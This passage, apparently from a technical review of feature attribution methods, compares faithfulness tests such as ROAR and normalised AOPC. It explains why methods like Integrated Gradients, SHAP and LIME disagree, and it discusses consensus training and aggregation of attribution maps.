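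The conflict between tests has been traced to features with negative scores. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so strongly negative ones remain, and the retrained network can learn from them. Such features may well be part of the object. Suppose a network's raw scores for "kite" and "eagle" are 2 and 0, which gives "kite" a probability of 88%. If adding a patch raises them to 3 and 2, the probability falls to 73%. The patch is evidence for "kite", but it gets a negative score because it is stronger evidence for "eagle".

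This convincingly explains how ROAR can underrate a method. The case for keeping features instead of removing them is weaker, because Cai and colleagues support it partly by showing that this approach ranks Integrated Gradients first, as they expected from theory. Their tests also fill removed pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which may favour that method.

The results on ImageNet suggest that this matters. For these larger tests, Cai and colleagues retrained only the final layer and measured the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the highest-scoring features and one for removing the features with the largest absolute scores. On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 and GradientSHAP 20.7. In Kavak and Wachinger's study, which used the same type of network and also took its photographs from ImageNet, GradientSHAP scored better than Integrated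 Gradients on all five faithfulness tests. The two studies could therefore lead someone to choose different methods, although they differ in more than the fill.

On Swin-T, a transformer, Integrated Gradients scored 3.3, hardly better than random, while GradientSHAP scored 15.6. A version of Integrated Gradients with added noise was best on both networks, at about 30. Cai and colleagues suggest that effects may cancel along the straight line from the baseline to the input. For example, with $f(x) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the two features are always equal along the line, so Integrated Gradients gives both a score of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output.

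### Comparing removal scores between text models

On text, recent work has concentrated on a different problem, which is whether removal scores mean the same thing for different models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, studied twelve classifiers based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, with eight methods that included LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients. AOPC is the pixel-flipping average. If $S_i$ contains the first $i$ features in the removal order, then

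$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big[f(N) - f(N\setminus S_i)\big].$$

Removing the highest-scoring words first gives a whole-curve version of comprehensiveness, and removing the lowest-scoring first gives a whole-curve version of sufficiency.

Even perfect explanations of different models can get different scores. For example, two linear models might each have four features, with contributions of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Removing the features in the correct order gives an AOPC of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies more on a single feature.

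Edin and colleagues therefore search for the removal orders with the lowest and highest possible AOPC for each text and model, and rescale:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max}-\text{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

On short restaurant reviews, the highest possible AOPC was about 0.8 for one BERT model and 0.3 for one RoBERTa model, so a score of 0.25 would be poor for the BERT model but close to perfect for the RoBERTa model.

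Normalising changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of methods. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 for methods. For models, it fell as low as 0.25 (comprehensiveness on news articles), although normalising sufficiency on the SNLI sentence pairs left their order unchanged. This largely follows from the formula, because rescaling can't change the order of the methods for a single text and model. Any change in their ranking has to come from averaging over texts with different limits.

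Normalised scores therefore don't show whether LIME or Integrated Gradients explains a given classifier better. Normalisation does matter when comparing how faithful explanations are across models, and Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that made such comparisons without it.

### A quarter of the features or the whole curve

These tests differ in how much of the input they mask, and several average over a wide range.

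| Test | Share of features masked |
|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | Whole curve, 0% to 100% |
| Faithfulness estimate and monotonicity correlation | Whole input, in 48 groups |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of about 5% |
| Top-first and bottom-first accuracy | Average over shares up to 50% |
| ROAR, and keeping features before retraining | 90% only |
| Retraining only the final layer | 10% to 90%, in steps of 10 |
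| AOPC and its normalised version | Whole curve |

None of these studies reports which method scores best when a test masks or keeps exactly a quarter of the features, so there is no direct evidence of whether a different method scores best at other fractions when the models and methods compared are the same. The four-feature example showed that the best method can change with the fraction, but not how often it does on real networks.

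Hsieh and colleagues' tests come closest. If they masked from 5% to 50% in steps of five percentage points, as in their example, they masked 27.5% on average and exactly 25% at one step. They ranked the methods separately at each step before averaging the correlations, so publishing those rankings would show whether the best method changes from step to step.

The intended use of an explanation sometimes determines the cut-off for a faithfulness test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* discusses US lenders, who must give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. One bank's proposed procedure compares lists of a fixed length, so a test at that length is more relevant than an average over the whole curve. Similarly, someone who plans to highlight a quarter of an image should test the methods at that cut-off.

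## Why the methods disagree and whether disagreement is a fault

The four-feature example showed that attribution methods can disagree even when every calculation is exact. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and each fits some measurements better than others.

### Methods that answer different questions

Sarpong and Commey use the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. With the baseline $(1,0)$, it gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1, because only $x_2$ changes between baseline and input. Both results are correct, but each is relative to a different baseline.

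Cases like this are behind their principle that disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path, a perturbation distribution and a definition of the output when features are absent. They propose four steps for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and score the same kind of feature.
2. Compare their baselines and their definitions of an absent feature.
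3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with more samples or integration steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three checks reveal no mismatch.

These steps would catch several problems in the studies of agreement. LIME's explanations of a ResNet overlapped little more than they would by chance when the fill colour changed, so a mismatch at the second step alone can produce almost complete disagreement. Neely and colleagues did not run their methods twice on the same text, so their study does not settle the third step for DistilBERT.

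Some of the other disagreement also depends on the model, so the principle goes too far in blaming all of it on the methods' settings. If a model adds up separate effects of its features, exact Shapley values and exact Integrated Gradients are identical for the same baseline. If they differ, the model must combine features in some other way, such as multiplying them, so the difference is information about the model even though the two methods follow different paths. Two methods that matched on every item would differ in little except approximation error.

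Sarpong and Commey also give a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. It covers the model and output, the features, the baseline, the meaning of absence, the path or sampling design, the method's mathematical guarantees, the approximation budget, a check that the map depends on the model, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and known failure modes. The "features" item includes any use of absolute values or thresholds, so a study that keeps the top quarter should report that as part of its method.

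### Linear approximations over different neighbourhoods

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes more exactly how the questions behind the methods differ. It shows that eight common methods all fit a linear function to the model, but over different sets of inputs around $x$. Some match the model's outputs on those inputs, and others match its gradients. The table covers seven of the eight methods, with a zero baseline.

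| Method | Inputs used for the fit | What the linear function matches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $x$ plus vanishingly small noise | Gradient |
| SmoothGrad | $x$ plus Gaussian noise | Gradient |
| Integrated Gradients | $x$ multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradient |
| Gradient times input | $x$ multiplied by a number just below 1 | Gradient |
| LIME | Masked copies of $x$, weighted by proximity | Output |
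| KernelSHAP | Masked copies of $x$, with Shapley weights | Output |
| Occlusion | Masks that single out one feature | Output |

SmoothGrad shows how this works. A linear function with weights $w$ has the gradient $w$ everywhere, so the best fit minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\,\big\|\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)-w\big\|^2.$$

The vector with the smallest average squared distance to a set of vectors is their mean. The solution is therefore $w=\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)]$, which is the SmoothGrad score.

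Under this account, the methods should fall into two groups when the model is close to linear. For $f(x)=\sum_i w_ix_i$, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad return $w_i$, while the other five return $w_ix_i$. Using 100 test cases, Han and colleagues found these two groups on a network with three hidden layers that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 statistics about the country.

The grouping holds up less well on text. On news articles, Krishna and colleagues found that gradient-based methods agreed more with one another than with LIME and KernelSHAP, although the theory groups Integrated Gradients and gradient times input with those two. On DistilBERT, the mean Kendall's tau between LIME and Integrated Gradients was only 0.17. These results are consistent with the theory, because methods in the same group still use different inputs for the fit and will diverge as the model becomes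 less linear. But the theory can't predict how much two methods will agree on a large network without some measure of how non-linear the network is.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $D$ be the smallest worst-case error that any linear approximation to the model can achieve over all inputs. However well a linear explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $D$. They prove this by picking an input where the explanation fits badly and building a neighbourhood that contains it. So no linear explanation of a non-linear model can be accurate everywhere, but the bad neighbourhood may be far from any input that a user cares about.

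In their removal tests, they first replaced the lowest-ranked features with zero, and the five methods that return $w_ix_i$ did best. When they added Gaussian noise to those features instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. A faithfulness test therefore favours methods whose neighbourhood resembles the one it uses.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a feature's score reveals how the output would respond if that feature changed. Their main theorem has four conditions:

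- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the output at $x$ minus the average output over the baseline.
- The method is linear in a specific sense. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.
- The feature is continuous, and the baseline puts some probability on values outside the range of changes that the user asks about.
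- The set of possible models is rich enough to contain any function that has the behaviour in question near $x$ and is piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size normally qualify.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet the first two conditions. Now suppose a user wants to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as a rising and a falling output, and decides from the scores alone. Specificity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability of recognising the second, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

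$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip achieves equality, so in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing.

Two models with a single feature show why the methods can disagree. Model A is $f(x)=x/2$. Model B is $f(x)=2x$ up to $x=1$ and $f(x)=3-x$ above that. Both models output 0 at the baseline, $x=0$, and 1 at the input, $x=2$, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in $x$ from the input raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. The plain gradient, which isn't a complete method, is 0.5 for A and −1 for B at the input.

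The theorem limits what can be inferred from attribution scores. It covers only complete and linear methods, which leaves out the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, and it doesn't imply that methods disagree. In the construction behind the proof, every complete and linear method gives the feature the same score, but the local behaviour still can't be inferred from it. So the theorem is better evidence against trusting methods when they agree than for expecting them to disagree. Sarpong and Commey summarise it too loosely when they write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties at once, and that disagreement between methods is therefore mathematically unavoidable.

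LIME with masks has the same limitation, because masked inputs never include nearby values of a feature. Models A and B would give identical outputs on those inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues tested a different version of LIME, which fits a linear function to copies of the input with small Gaussian noise.

Worst cases may be rare among trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a family of one-feature polynomials with a random coefficient, they prove that a complete and linear score has the opposite sign to the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient,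 SmoothGrad and the noise version of LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

The image result is weak evidence about patches, because Bilodeau and colleagues treated single pixels as features and sampled ten for each test, and one pixel usually has a tiny effect. Someone who highlights the top quarter of a photograph probably wants to know what happens when those patches are removed, not when they become slightly brighter. The theorem doesn't cover removal, because it requires the baseline to have values outside the range of changes. It also doesn't apply directly to words that are either present or deleted.

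The plain gradient has the same problem for larger changes. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down what the model could predict on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. The paper proves for tabular data that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP values are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Both become informative when the possible models are simple enough, for instance if their gradients and curvature are small or the trees are shallow. A user who knows something about how smooth a model is can therefore learn more from the same explanation.

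### Simulated data with known effects

Real data come without a correct answer for each feature. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, created one by simulating tabular data in which the outcome is a sum of separate effects:

$$Y=\beta_0+\beta_1\,g(X_1)+\dots+\beta_p\,g(X_p)+\varepsilon.$$

The function $g$ sets the shape of the effects, the coefficients set their strength, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. In the first two experiments, Koenen and Wright trained networks on 12 features, repeated each simulation 200 times, and calculated the correlation between each feature's true effects and its scores over 1,000 test cases. In the third, only 10 of 20 features had an effect, and they checked whether each method ranked those 10 highest.

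| Type of method | Examples | Tracking a feature's effect across cases | Finding the ten features that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope only | Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | Poor | Nearly perfect for linear effects |
| Implicit zero baseline | Gradient times input | Good for linear effects, worse for others | Generally weaker |
| One chosen baseline | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | Very good with the average as baseline | Clearly weaker than with many baselines |
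| Many baselines | GradientSHAP, DeepSHAP | Very good, and best for weak effects | Most reliable overall |

For a linear effect, the plain gradient gives a feature the same score, its coefficient, in every case. It therefore fails the test of tracking an effect that varies with the feature's value, but passes the test of identifying the features with large coefficients.

The last two types of method track the true effects almost equally well but rank features differently. Consider $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2$, whose inputs average 0 and 2, at the point $(1,\,2.1)$. Integrated Gradients gives scores of 1 and 2.1 with a zero baseline, which ranks $x_2$ first, but 1 and 0.1 with the averages as the baseline, which ranks $x_1$ first. Changing the baseline shifts all of $x_2$'s scores by 2, which leaves their correlation with the true effect unchanged but can reverse the ranking for a single input. A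 study that keeps only the top half or quarter of features would report a disagreement here.

Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement. Their simulations show that baselines can cause it, but the data have no interactions or correlated features, which leaves little room for other causes. When a model only adds up separate effects, all complete and linear methods agree once they share a baseline, as Bilodeau and colleagues' definitions imply. In the four-feature example, the methods share a baseline and still disagree, because the model multiplies three of the features. Image and text classifiers presumably contain many such interactions, so we can't infer from the simulations how much of the disagreement on those models comes from baselines.

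### Training models so that explanations agree

One response to disagreement is to change the model. Schwarzschild and colleagues add a term to the training objective that rewards correlation between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. They tested it on small networks trained on three tabular datasets, each with six or seven features.

On housing data, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods rose from 87% to 96% on unseen cases. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was used in training, rose from 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, to 79%. On electricity data, the extra term reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points, and on all three datasets the networks remained more accurate than a linear model.

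Two methods could also agree because both have become uninformative. To check for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features with no predictive value. On the electricity data, LIME placed at least one of them in its top five in 11.8% of cases after ordinary training and 9.1% after consensus training, compared with over 98% by chance. LIME was therefore not ranking features at random, but this doesn't show that consensus training makes the methods rank the useful features more faithfully, and the study included no removal test.

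Explanations of the new networks may be more faithful, because these networks were closer to linear and a linear explanation fits a nearly linear model better. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, also reduced the error of a linear fit but hardly improved agreement, so Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that linearity alone isn't enough to produce agreement. However, they measured the fit by its absolute error, which would also fall if weight decay made the outputs smaller.

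Even if consensus training makes the explanations more faithful, they describe the new model. Someone explaining an existing classifier's decision therefore can't use the training to find out which of two conflicting explanations was right.

### Combining attributions

Another response keeps the model and merges the explanations. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, take a weighted average of several maps, $\phi^\omega=\sum_i\omega_i\phi^i$, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. They choose the weights separately for each prediction to minimise a squared-error measure $Q$, such as infidelity or the average change in the map under small changes to the image. In the simplest case, where $Q$ is the squared distance from some target map, their theorem becomes

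$$Q(\phi^\omega)=\sum_i\omega_i\,Q(\phi^i)-\sum_i\omega_i\,\|\phi^i-\phi^\omega\|^2.$$

The last term measures how far the maps are from their average, so for given individual errors, averaging them helps more when they disagree more. Suppose two methods give a feature scores of 0 and 10, and the ideal score is 4. Their squared errors are 16 and 36, an average of 26. The mean score of 5 has a squared error of 1, and the gain of 25 equals the mean squared distance of the two scores from 5. But if the ideal score is 0, the mean has a squared error of 25 while the first method has none. Averaging therefore beats the methods' average error but may do worse than the best method, which fits Xu and colleagues' finding that an average of ten methods did worse than the best of them.

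A plain average of several attribution methods can score worse than the best single method. Weights optimised for a chosen measure avoid this on that measure, because they can put all the weight on one method. On ResNet-18, the average change in attributions under small perturbations was 0.483 for the most stable single method, 0.529 for a plain average and 0.410 for weights optimised for stability (lower is better).

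Guided Backpropagation was the most stable single method there, but Sarpong and Commey's survey lists it among the methods that fail a basic check, because its map changes too little when random numbers replace the network's weights. A map that depends less on the model can easily be more stable, so optimising for stability may favour the wrong method. Optimising for infidelity is closer to the goal, but the result depends on the perturbations used to measure it. On MobileNetV2, weights chosen for infidelity gave less stable maps than the best single method (0.792 against 0.747).

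Combining attribution maps hides the disagreement without resolving it. If one method highlights the object because removing it lowers the output, and another highlights the background because the output is sensitive to small changes there, the average of the two maps measures neither the effect of removal nor the sensitivity to small changes.

### Choosing a method by the question

The remaining response to disagreement is to decide first what the explanation should predict. Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover a linear model exactly. For continuous inputs, these are the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication by the input. For features that are either present or absent, they are LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. Within each group, the user then picks the neighbourhood that suits the purpose.

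This advice lets users say what would count as a wrong explanation. It fits tabular data better than photographs, where pixel values are continuous but users often want to know the effect of hiding whole regions. A method that passes the test on a linear model may still fit a non-linear one poorly, even in the right neighbourhood.

Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest answering the question by running the model directly. For example, one can test whether a ten-pixel watermark affects a prediction by trying many values for those pixels. They calculate that about 20,000 predictions would detect a relevant effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output can't change faster than a known limit. For a selection of patches, the check can take as little computation as the single run that tests whether the selection is consistent.

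Choosing an attribution method by the question it answers does not necessarily make methods agree more. A gradient map and a SHAP map may still differ, but the user doesn't have to treat the difference as a conflict, because the maps answer different questions. When two methods answer the same question, their agreement still needs a separate check against the model, because missingness bias can affect both in the same way.
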